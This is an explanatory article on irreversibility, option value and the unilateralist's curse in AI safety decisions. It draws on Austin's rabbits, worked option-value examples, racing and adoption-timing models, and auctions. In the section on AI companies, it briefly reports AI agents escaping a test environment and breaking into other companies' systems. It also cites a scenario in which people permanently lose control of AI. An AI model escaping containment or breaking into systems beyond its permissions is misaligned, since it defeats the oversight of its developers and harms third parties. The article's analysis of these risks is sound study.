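# Irreversibility, option value and the unilateralist's curse in AI safety decisions

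## What are irreversibility, option value and the unilateralist's curse?

Irreversibility, option value and the unilateralist's curse are ideas from economics and philosophy about decisions that one party makes but that affect many others. A decision is irreversible when nobody can later undo its main effects without unacceptable sacrifice. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a step to happen too often when any one of several actors can take it alone, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. All three matter for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because people in that field have taken large steps on their own judgement and some of those steps may have made matters worse.

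A standard example of the unilateralist's curse is Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Victoria. Austin, a wealthy English settler, wanted something to hunt on his estate, and a ship landed 24 rabbits for him at Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his decision as a case where acting alone clearly turned out badly. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, but Austin was the one who did, and he reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm".

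By 1865 Austin was telling the local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his land. The rabbits spread across the continent at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate recorded for an introduced mammal, and they still cost Australian agriculture about $200 million a year. These figures come from *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022), which also settled an old argument about where the rabbits came from. The study compared the DNA of 187 rabbits from Australasia, Britain and France. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres. The group's closest wild relatives live in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught his rabbits.

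Australians have spent well over a century trying to undo the introduction of rabbits. At the height of the effort, they had an estimated 320,000 kilometres of rabbit-proof fence, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*. The most famous stretch, in Western Australia, was completed only after rabbits had passed it. Two viruses, which spread from 1950 and 1995, killed enormous numbers of rabbits until the survivors developed resistance. At least 150 million rabbits remain, down from 600 million in the late 1940s. Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees, since people can reduce the damage through continued effort but cannot restore the conditions of 1858.

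The story has two warning signs. The step was irreversible, and one man took it based on his own estimate of the consequences when others who could have taken it had not.

The second of these fits Austin less neatly than the usual account suggests. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, found more than 90 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits on the mainland and islands before Austin did. Most of those rabbits died out or didn't spread, which Peacock and Abbott attribute to native predators, chiefly the quoll, a small carnivorous marsupial. Alves and colleagues put more weight on breeding, because the earlier rabbits were mostly tame, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, while Austin's shipment included wild-caught ones. Alves and colleagues know of no other record that explicitly describes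 a release of wild rabbits on the mainland. We don't know whether anyone else considered introducing wild rabbits and decided against it, which matters because the curse is about people who consider an action and decline it, and such people seldom leave a record.

### Why good intentions do not help

A backfire here is an outcome in which a step meant to lower risk raises it instead. Austin's release was a disaster but not a backfire, because he wanted sport and was not trying to protect anyone. AI tools that search software for security flaws could produce a backfire. Their makers want owners to find and patch the flaws first, but attackers can use the same tools to find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and warns that research meant to make society more resilient to AI may inadvertently increase the danger.

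Sincerely wanting to reduce risk does not protect a person from the worst mistakes, because a well-meant step can still backfire if they misjudge its effects. In the simple probability model that Bostrom and colleagues use, every actor cares only about the common good and is as likely to overrate a step as to underrate it. But the people who underrate a bad step do nothing, while anyone who overrates it enough goes ahead. The bad steps that happen therefore come from the people who overrate them most. Good motives may even make things a little worse, since a person who feels sure of acting for everyone has less reason to suspect their own enthusiasm.

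The story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, shows how this can look to the person making the decision. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction and an enormous explosion might be possible. He resolved to tell no one. After war broke out, he judged it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors credit this disclosure with setting off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Bostrom and his coauthors think it may be too soon to call his disclosure a mistake. If it was one, it came from two estimates he made in good faith, under pressure and with very little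 information.

### Three kinds of AI decision

People who worry about AI have faced decisions they can't fully reverse mainly when founding companies, publishing research and releasing models. A founder can resign or close the company, but can't make the investors and rivals it attracted leave the field. A researcher can retract a paper, but readers who learned a dangerous method from it will still know the method. A developer that has let others copy a model can't take the copies back.

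That last sentence is true of some releases and false of others, because of what a model physically is. After training, a language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights determine how much each part of the input affects the output, and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, they "capture what the model has learned". Finding good values for them through training is slow and expensive, but copying them afterwards is cheap because they are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, and can also train it further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

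With hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights only on its own servers, and users get answers through a website or by connecting their own software to the service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) treats this arrangement as the usual meaning of "closed model". The developer can choose its customers, watch for abuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or switch the model off.

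An open-weight release puts a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says the label is usually wrong because developers rarely publish the training data and the rest of the training process too. The framework describes open-weight releases as one-directional, since a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Some of its contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights itself, so the point does not come only from people hostile to openness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says more strongly that once weights are out, the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly".

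A developer that first offers hosted access to a model can still publish the weights next year, when it knows more about how people use the model. It loses that choice if it publishes them today. All else being equal, then, starting with hosted access is worth more. The extra value is a simple case of option value, and economists have a formula for calculating it.

Waiting usually has drawbacks too, though, and Tse and colleagues list what people lose while a model's weights are unreleased. Some research into a model's inner workings needs the weights themselves, and a hospital, for example, may be unable to send patients' records to someone else's server. Permanence also protects a release's benefits, because a developer that changes its mind or goes bankrupt cannot take an open model away from the people who rely on it. Governments face a version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues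 call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. Irreversibility is a reason to ask for more evidence before taking a step, but it does not show that the step is a bad one.

### Irreversible is one thing, solo is another

The two warning signs often occur together, so they are easy to treat as one, but Australia's next big step with rabbits had only the first. Scientists had suggested as early as 1918 that the myxoma virus, which is deadly to European rabbits, might control them. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a history of the virus, describes what followed. During the 1930s researchers tested how lethal the virus was and whether it infected other species. They then tried it in the field, but the country was so dry that there were no mosquitoes to carry it, and it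 died out. CSIRO, the national science agency, ran new trials in the Murray Valley in 1950. Heavy rain that December brought mosquitoes, and within one summer the disease had spread across much of south-eastern Australia, at a speed that shocked the scientists.

Nobody could have reversed the release of the virus. But a public body released it, under public pressure and after three decades of proposals and tests, and a scientist who was unusually optimistic about the virus had to convince many colleagues. However, how "joint" a decision is depends on whom one counts. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when a step has effects across borders, leaving it to each country's laws only moves the problem up to the level of countries, where the most optimistic one decides.

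The opposite case is a unilateral step that is easy to reverse. Suppose one company offers hosted access to a new kind of model that its competitors have all judged too risky to offer, sees trouble within a week, and withdraws it. The company acted alone and may have been wrong, but most of any harm ended when it withdrew the model. The curse still applies in a milder form, as Bostrom and colleagues note, because undoing a mistake takes resources, some harm can occur before anyone notices the mistake, and actors who disagree may waste effort doing and undoing the same thing.

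They consider the problem more serious when the step is irreversible. If a group has to agree before anything happens, its more doubtful members can stop a mistake in advance, and if the step is reversible, they can correct it afterwards. They can do neither when one member takes an irreversible step alone.

Suppose ten laboratories have each found the same dangerous result. Nine decide not to publish until they understand it better, so they lose credit, work more slowly and perhaps delay a defence. Waiting has option value because they can still choose later whether to make the result public, but only as long as the tenth laboratory also waits. If it publishes, none of the ten can keep the result private. The most common argument against waiting relies on the same fact, since it says that somebody else will publish soon anyway. The strength of that argument depends on how soon this would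 happen and whether anybody else would really publish.

### Judging a decision before its outcome

Warning signs are easy to find once a decision is known to have gone wrong. A decision rule is useful only if someone could have applied it with the information available at the time. This is called the ex ante test, and the rabbit story does worse on it than one might expect.

The first sign was there in 1859, when anyone could have worked out that rabbits which had bred in open country would be very hard to round up. But nobody had much reason to expect an invasion, because settlers had been bringing rabbits to the mainland for seventy years with little effect. Learned opinion was also on Austin's side. Farley's *‘The Menace of Acclimatization’* describes moving animals and plants between continents as a fashionable branch of science in the mid-nineteenth century. The society that Victorians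 founded for this purpose in 1861 was among the largest and richest of its kind in the world, and Australian naturalists did not consistently oppose the practice until the later 1930s.

This makes Austin an awkward example of the curse. If he had asked his neighbours and the colony's leading naturalists, they might well have told him to go ahead, since his optimism seems to have been close to the average. Consulting other people protects much better against an unusual error than against one they all share.

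How often a rule flags a decision also matters. Alves and colleagues report that at least 30 per cent of the 90-odd earlier importations, or at least 27, ended in releases into the wild. A rule against releasing animals that one cannot recall would have flagged all of these as well as Austin's release. The earlier ones would have been false alarms, meaning decisions that the signs flag but that do no great damage. (A miss is the opposite error, a harmful decision that the signs fail to flag.) For rabbits, the rule would have been worthwhile, since each false alarm would have deprived a landowner of some hunting, while the one true alarm would have saved Australian farmers a fortune. A false alarm can do much more harm if it stops a safety company from opening or a defensive technique from being published, and the same ratio of false alarms to true ones might then be unacceptable.

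The choice of cases can also distort the answer. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that historical examples make acting alone look better than it is, because later generations remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. Austin is famous for being wrong, but hardly anyone has heard of the settlers whose rabbits died. A fair test has to include decisions like theirs, where someone took the same kind of step and it had little effect.

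## When is it worth waiting before a step that cannot be undone?

The economic case for waiting came from work on land use. A government can build on a forest this year or next, but it cannot restore the forest once it has built. The usual method was to estimate the expected benefit of building, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and to build if it was positive. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this method leads to too much building when people will later learn more about the land's value. It overstates the case for building now because it ignores that waiting keeps the choice open. The same is true of publishing a model's weights, since a developer that waits can still publish them later but cannot take them back once they are out.

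Henry (1974) reached the same conclusion in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* from a plan for a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. A planner who would accept any bet at fair odds still has a reason to wait, because waiting may let them avoid the losing bets.

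Economists call this kind of option value "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

### A formula and an example

Let V be the total value of a step, for everyone it affects, compared with not taking it. V is uncertain, and E(V) is its average. Suppose that waiting will bring a signal, such as the result of a test. The value of that information is

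E[max(0, E(V | signal))] − max(0, E(V))

The part after the minus sign is the value of the best decision without the signal. People take the step if its average value is positive, and otherwise they leave it and get zero. In the first part, E(V | signal) is the average after the signal arrives, and "max" again means that people act only if it is positive. The outer E averages over all the signals that might arrive. The difference is never negative, because people can ignore the signal, and it is zero if no possible signal would change the decision. Irreversibility matters because it forces people to choose between acting now and using the information. If they could undo the step without losing anything, they could take it today and reverse it if bad news came.

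Suppose a step has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −120. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, so it looks worthwhile on expected value alone. But suppose a year of research would reveal which outcome the step will have. Someone who waits will act only if the news is good, so they get 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, which averages 60. The information is therefore worth 60 − 12 = 48 before counting the delay. If a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today, waiting is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, which is still 42 more than acting now.

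Companies face the same problem when they decide whether to build a factory. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the fact that companies usually cannot get their money back after investing, but can wait until they know more about prices, costs and the market. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed the theory in a 1994 book, which treats the chance to invest like a financial option, a right to buy something at a fixed price without any obligation to do so. Investing uses up the option, so the expected profit has to cover the value of the lost option, not just exceed zero.

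In the example, expected value alone favours taking the step once the chance of the good outcome passes 55 per cent. But someone who could get a definite answer by waiting a year should act today only if that chance is above 92 per cent. Above that level, the bad outcome is too unlikely for avoiding it to justify a year's delay.

The book left economists with two option values. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asked how they are related, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. The 1974 version measures the value of learning to someone who will wait anyway, while Dixit and Pindyck's also subtracts the loss from waiting. In the example, the 1974 value is 0.9 × 48 = 43.2. Receiving the expected 12 a year late loses 1.2, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is the 42 already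 calculated.

These results hold most clearly for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the results need changing when people can develop part of the land and leave the rest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the bias against irreversible steps is correct in more cases than economists had recognised, but can fail when people strongly dislike shifting consumption from one year to another.

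### What if the research is weak?

Waiting is better by 42 in the example because of four assumptions, any of which can be false: the research produces useful information, nobody has to take the step to get that information, the step is still available a year later, and the delay does no irreversible harm of its own.

Waiting has less of an advantage if the research can be wrong. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, the advantage falls from 42 to about 23. At 57 per cent, the advantage is almost gone. At 55 per cent, the research has no value even to someone who does not mind the delay, because the step would still look slightly worth taking after a bad result. A pause is useless for the same reason if nobody uses it to run a test that could change the decision.

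### What if a rival acts first?

The chance to decide later may also disappear. Suppose a laboratory is considering the step from the example, and if it waits, a rival will immediately take the same step with probability r. The expected value is 12 if the rival acts, the same as if the laboratory had acted, and 54 if the rival does not. Waiting is therefore worth 54(1 − r) + 12r, which is 42(1 − r) more than acting now. This advantage is 21 if r is 0.5 and 4.2 if r is 0.9.

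The advantage of waiting shrinks as r rises but never becomes negative. For a laboratory that cares only about the total outcome, a rival who would do exactly the same thing weakens the reason to wait but, without a further assumption, gives no reason to hurry.

The laboratory may want to be first. If it gets nothing when the rival beats it, waiting is worth 54(1 − r), and acting now is better once r passes 78 per cent. Or it may believe that the rival would do the job badly. If the rival's version has an expected value of −20 and the laboratory can prevent it by moving first, then even a laboratory with no interest in winning should move once r passes 57 per cent. People who argue that somebody less careful will otherwise do it are relying on this second case, so they need to show both that the rival is worse and that moving first would stop the rival.

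Economists have begun to model these motives for AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into parts that come from the contest itself, from impatience, and from risks that fall on others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of disaster if AGI arrives rises.

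The probability r also depends on what rivals can see and believe about each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic indicated they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why two firms with that preference might still not stop. In their model, every advance by the leading firm raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. While the risk is low, each firm keeps advancing regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

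Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though never earlier than a firm without competitors would. If each firm finds out too slowly, both may rationally race forever, which makes disaster certain. Neither firm stops if mistrust is also too high, meaning that each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop under any circumstances. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. In this model, a laboratory achieves more by holding back if its rivals can check that it is doing so.

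### What if people can learn only by acting?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the logic of waiting to AI as a whole. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to switch back. They assume the damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when misused. Society learns simply because time passes, since each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely to come.

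In this model, it is best to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20 per cent and the chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology at one half. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. With the old technology improving by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. It takes this long partly because learning is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen only from 20 per cent to about 8.

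If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption because the damage from a disaster also grows faster, and because a short delay loses little when the benefits keep growing at nearly the rate at which people discount the future. This holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology's whole output in a sector. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

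Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this, as could a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, though less precisely. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their parameter values are hugely uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are best read as showing that long delays can be reasonable, not as forecasts of how long AI adoption should take.

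The most important assumption is that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so people learn nothing if nobody adopts it.

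Suppose the +100 or −120 in the worked example is a yearly result of adopting AI everywhere, and that people can abandon it after a year. Full adoption is worth 12 in the first year and reveals which result is the real one. That knowledge makes the second year worth 54, for a total of 66. Waiting for the first year teaches people nothing and is worth only 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worth just 22.8, because people cannot abandon AI if it proves harmful. The best choice is then to adopt AI in about 64 per cent of the economy, which is worth about 28. That share gives people a good chance of discovering a harm while part of the economy is still protected from it.

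Gans also compares how much people should adopt in the first period with how much they should adopt if learning were impossible:

| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| They learn by adopting | Adopt more | Adopt less if current estimates favour AI; possibly more if they do not |
| They learn without adopting | No change | Adopt less if current estimates favour AI; no change if they do not |

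The usual advice to wait and learn is sound mainly for people who already lean towards an irreversible step, and most clearly when they can learn without taking it. Whether they can depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests can find a system's direct effects but may miss how people change their behaviour around it. For example, AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but later help them by giving them personal tuition.

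Some harms may become apparent only with both use and time, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for that. The paper models a regulator who does not know how a firm learns or how much more the firm stands to gain than society does. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and is revised as evidence comes in. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would always have reason to keep to later. A firm that moves more slowly than the cap does society no harm in the model, because it can still stop at a low level if bad news arrives. However, the model has only one firm, so it does not cover a competitor outside the regulator's reach that ignores the limit.

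A single organisation can run a trial before it commits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, finds that faster progress can make AI more valuable but make today's version a worse one to commit to. A pilot is attractive when its lessons carry over to later systems, although a company that would learn much more from full use may do better by adopting fully. But even a small trial keeps options open only if people can contain it, and nobody contained the 24 rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia, whose descendants spread across much of the continent.

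### What if waiting does harm?

The land economists could assume that a forest would still be there next year, but in climate policy delay itself can cause permanent damage. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a planner chooses between cutting emissions now and waiting to learn how strongly the climate responds to them. The information is useful, but the planner should cut now if the lasting damage from the extra emissions is large enough. In the worked example, waiting is likewise no longer worthwhile once a year's delay does more than 42 units of harm.

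In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. Bostrom assumes that it would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, if only people alive today count, launching at once gives more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

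Launching later may be better still, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. Let p be the risk today and k the rate at which it falls, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom derives the best delay as

(1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent it is more than nine years. If safety research achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait at all, unless the risk is so high that one should never launch. The longest delays come from progress that is slow but still worth having.

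The best time to launch superintelligence is sensitive to assumptions unrelated to AI, such as how much people discount future years. For a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give an optimal delay of zero if future years count as much as present ones, and 29 years if people discount future years at 3 per cent.

The timing of the wait also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the actual system, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. In a version of the model with repeated safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This applies the 1974 reasoning to a product launch.

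In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that the acceleration Bostrom's paper supports is abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote the paper's conclusions without its many qualifications. Bostrom replied that the focus on people alive today is only one component of a more plausible view. The paper's result depends largely on that focus. If future generations count too, extinction is a vastly greater loss than the deaths during a delay, and Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays could then be worthwhile.

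In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give a reason against delay besides the people who would die in the meantime: standing still is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. However, in a 2024 version of the paper, they defend acceleration across all sectors, which is weak support for speeding up the one technology that people fear most.

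Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the risk from each month in which people use a powerful model from the risk of each advance to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of use without removing any of the advances, so on its own it increases the total risk. It is worthwhile only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time.

How much progress is enough depends on how soon rivals could catch up. Gan's example uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The final stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1 per cent and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without protection, the final model's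 monthly risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. Even if the developer devotes all its computing power to this research, it takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available with the full year's delay.

A developer can keep both promises by doing safety research first and then catching up. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can run the original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Gan calculates that such a policy would leave an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe and deprive customers of 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. But no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has yet measured how productive it is.

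## Why do well-meaning actors who decide alone act too often?

The more people who could take an irreversible step, the less likely they are all to wait, even if each wants only what is best for everyone and judges as well as the rest. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries, any one of which could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, lowering the world's average temperature by almost a degree.

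### The model

Suppose any one of N actors can make a step happen by acting alone. The step has a true value V*, which is positive if the step would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*, but each actor has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error that is independent of the other actors' errors. An actor takes the step if its estimate is above zero and otherwise does nothing.

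If the step is harmful, an actor takes it only when the error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means bigger than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no bigger than x. One actor then holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, because independent probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

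Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor wrongly takes the step about 16 per cent of the time. Two actors both hold back with probability 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.71, so the chance that somebody acts is 29 per cent. The same calculation gives these results for larger groups and for milder and more serious harms:

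| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to rise, even though nobody's judgement gets worse. When V* is −1, the typical estimate is still −1 with five actors, but the highest of the five averages about +0.16, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit too low to make the step ever look good.

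With five actors, the expected loss is 0.42 for the mildest step in the table, 0.58 for the middle one and 0.22 for the worst. The curse does the most damage when a step is substantially harmful but not so harmful that everyone can see it.

That comparison assumes errors are equally large in every case, but they may well be larger for rare disasters. If both the harm and the typical error double, the chance that somebody acts does not change. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that small chances of enormous harm are hard to model because there is so little data. People therefore reach very different conclusions about them, which makes the curse worse.

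Extra actors make a good step more likely to be taken. A single actor takes a step worth +1 about 84 per cent of the time, and at least one of five actors almost always does. But the fifth actor adds almost nothing to that chance, and raises the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from 50 to 58 per cent. If a step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, one actor deciding alone gains 0.34 on average, while a group of five in which anyone can act gains only 0.21.

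### Auctions and juries

Economists already knew the same pattern from auctions. In 1971, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield tried to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. The oil under a piece of seabed is worth about the same to every bidder, but each company relies on its own geologists' estimate, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too high. The engineers called this the winner's curse. According to an excerpt from a book on the subject, published by Fortune (2025), the key insight is that the auctions a company won "were not a random sample of the bids they submitted".

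*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes 48 auctions in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three to five bidders typically made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost money because people bid more aggressively in larger groups when they should have bid more cautiously. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a similar test.

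The evidence from real auctions is less clear. One study that Thaler cites found that 62 per cent of 1,223 Gulf leases produced no oil or gas and companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease. Another used different assumptions about prices and interest rates and found that the companies made money overall, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more if they had bid less.

The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same structure, but they harm different people. A company that overpays for drilling rights loses its own money and can see the loss in its accounts. When someone acts for the common good and causes harm instead, everyone bears the loss, and the person who acted may never find out how large it was.

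The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, seems to suggest the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

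Both results hold because they concern different ways of using the same opinions. A majority vote depends on the middle of the group, where errors tend to cancel, while the most optimistic member determines the outcome when anyone can act alone. In the example with V* = −1, a majority vote among three people wrongly approves the step 7 per cent of the time, and a vote among five does so 3 per cent of the time. If any one of the five can act alone, somebody takes the step 58 per cent of the time.

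### What the curse does not need

The actors in the model are neither selfish nor biased. If they all overrated the step by 1 on average, each would have a 50 per cent chance of taking a step worth −1, and the chance that at least one of five took it would be 97 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat such optimism as a separate problem that makes the curse worse.

The curse can be useful when actors are too pessimistic. If everyone underestimates the value of each step by 1, a lone actor takes a step worth +1 only half the time, but at least one of five actors takes it 97 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five takes a step worth −1 is 11 per cent, which is still lower than the chance that a single unbiased actor takes it. Bostrom and colleagues think that such pessimism may be rare. It seems particularly unlikely among AI companies, because people who thought that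 building advanced AI was a bad idea mostly did not start AI companies.

The result assumes that people act on their own impression without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that fully rational actors would not all do this, which gives individuals a way to correct for the curse.

The curse does not require irreversibility either, and the formula has no term for it, but irreversibility increases the expected loss. With five actors and V* = −1, the expected loss is 0.58 if the step is permanent, but about 0.06 plus the cost of repairs if others can undo the step after a tenth of the harm has occurred.

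When a step is irreversible, reconsidering it over time also raises the risk in the way extra actors do, because one overly optimistic judgement at any point is enough. If the five actors reconsider the step every year and make fresh errors each time, the chance that somebody has taken it is 82 per cent after two years and 97 per cent after four. In practice the chance would rise more slowly, because people tend to repeat their old errors.

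### Do the assumptions hold for AI companies?

The size of the curse depends most on the assumption that the actors' errors are independent. If all the actors share exactly the same error, the chance that somebody acts stays at 16 per cent however many there are, because they all make the same decision. With five actors, the chance is about 41 per cent if half of the variation in their errors comes from a common source, and about 26 per cent if nine-tenths does.

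The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who share evidence, concepts and methods usually make similar mistakes, even when they don't influence one another. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay on LessWrong, imagines a population in which 90 per cent take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement should count for little more than the guru's opinion alone.

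AI companies share some of their evidence and outlook. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company should act as if this had happened to it. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development.

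The companies' errors still differ in part, because each knows things about its own models that the others do not. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the companies could reduce risk by testing models together and sharing information, but that fear of antitrust law may deter them. The curse is therefore probably weaker among AI companies than among five independent actors, for whom the figure is 58 per cent, but still present.

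Shared errors also make a vote among the companies a weaker safeguard. If they all made exactly the same error, a majority would approve a step worth −1 as often as a single company acting alone would take it.

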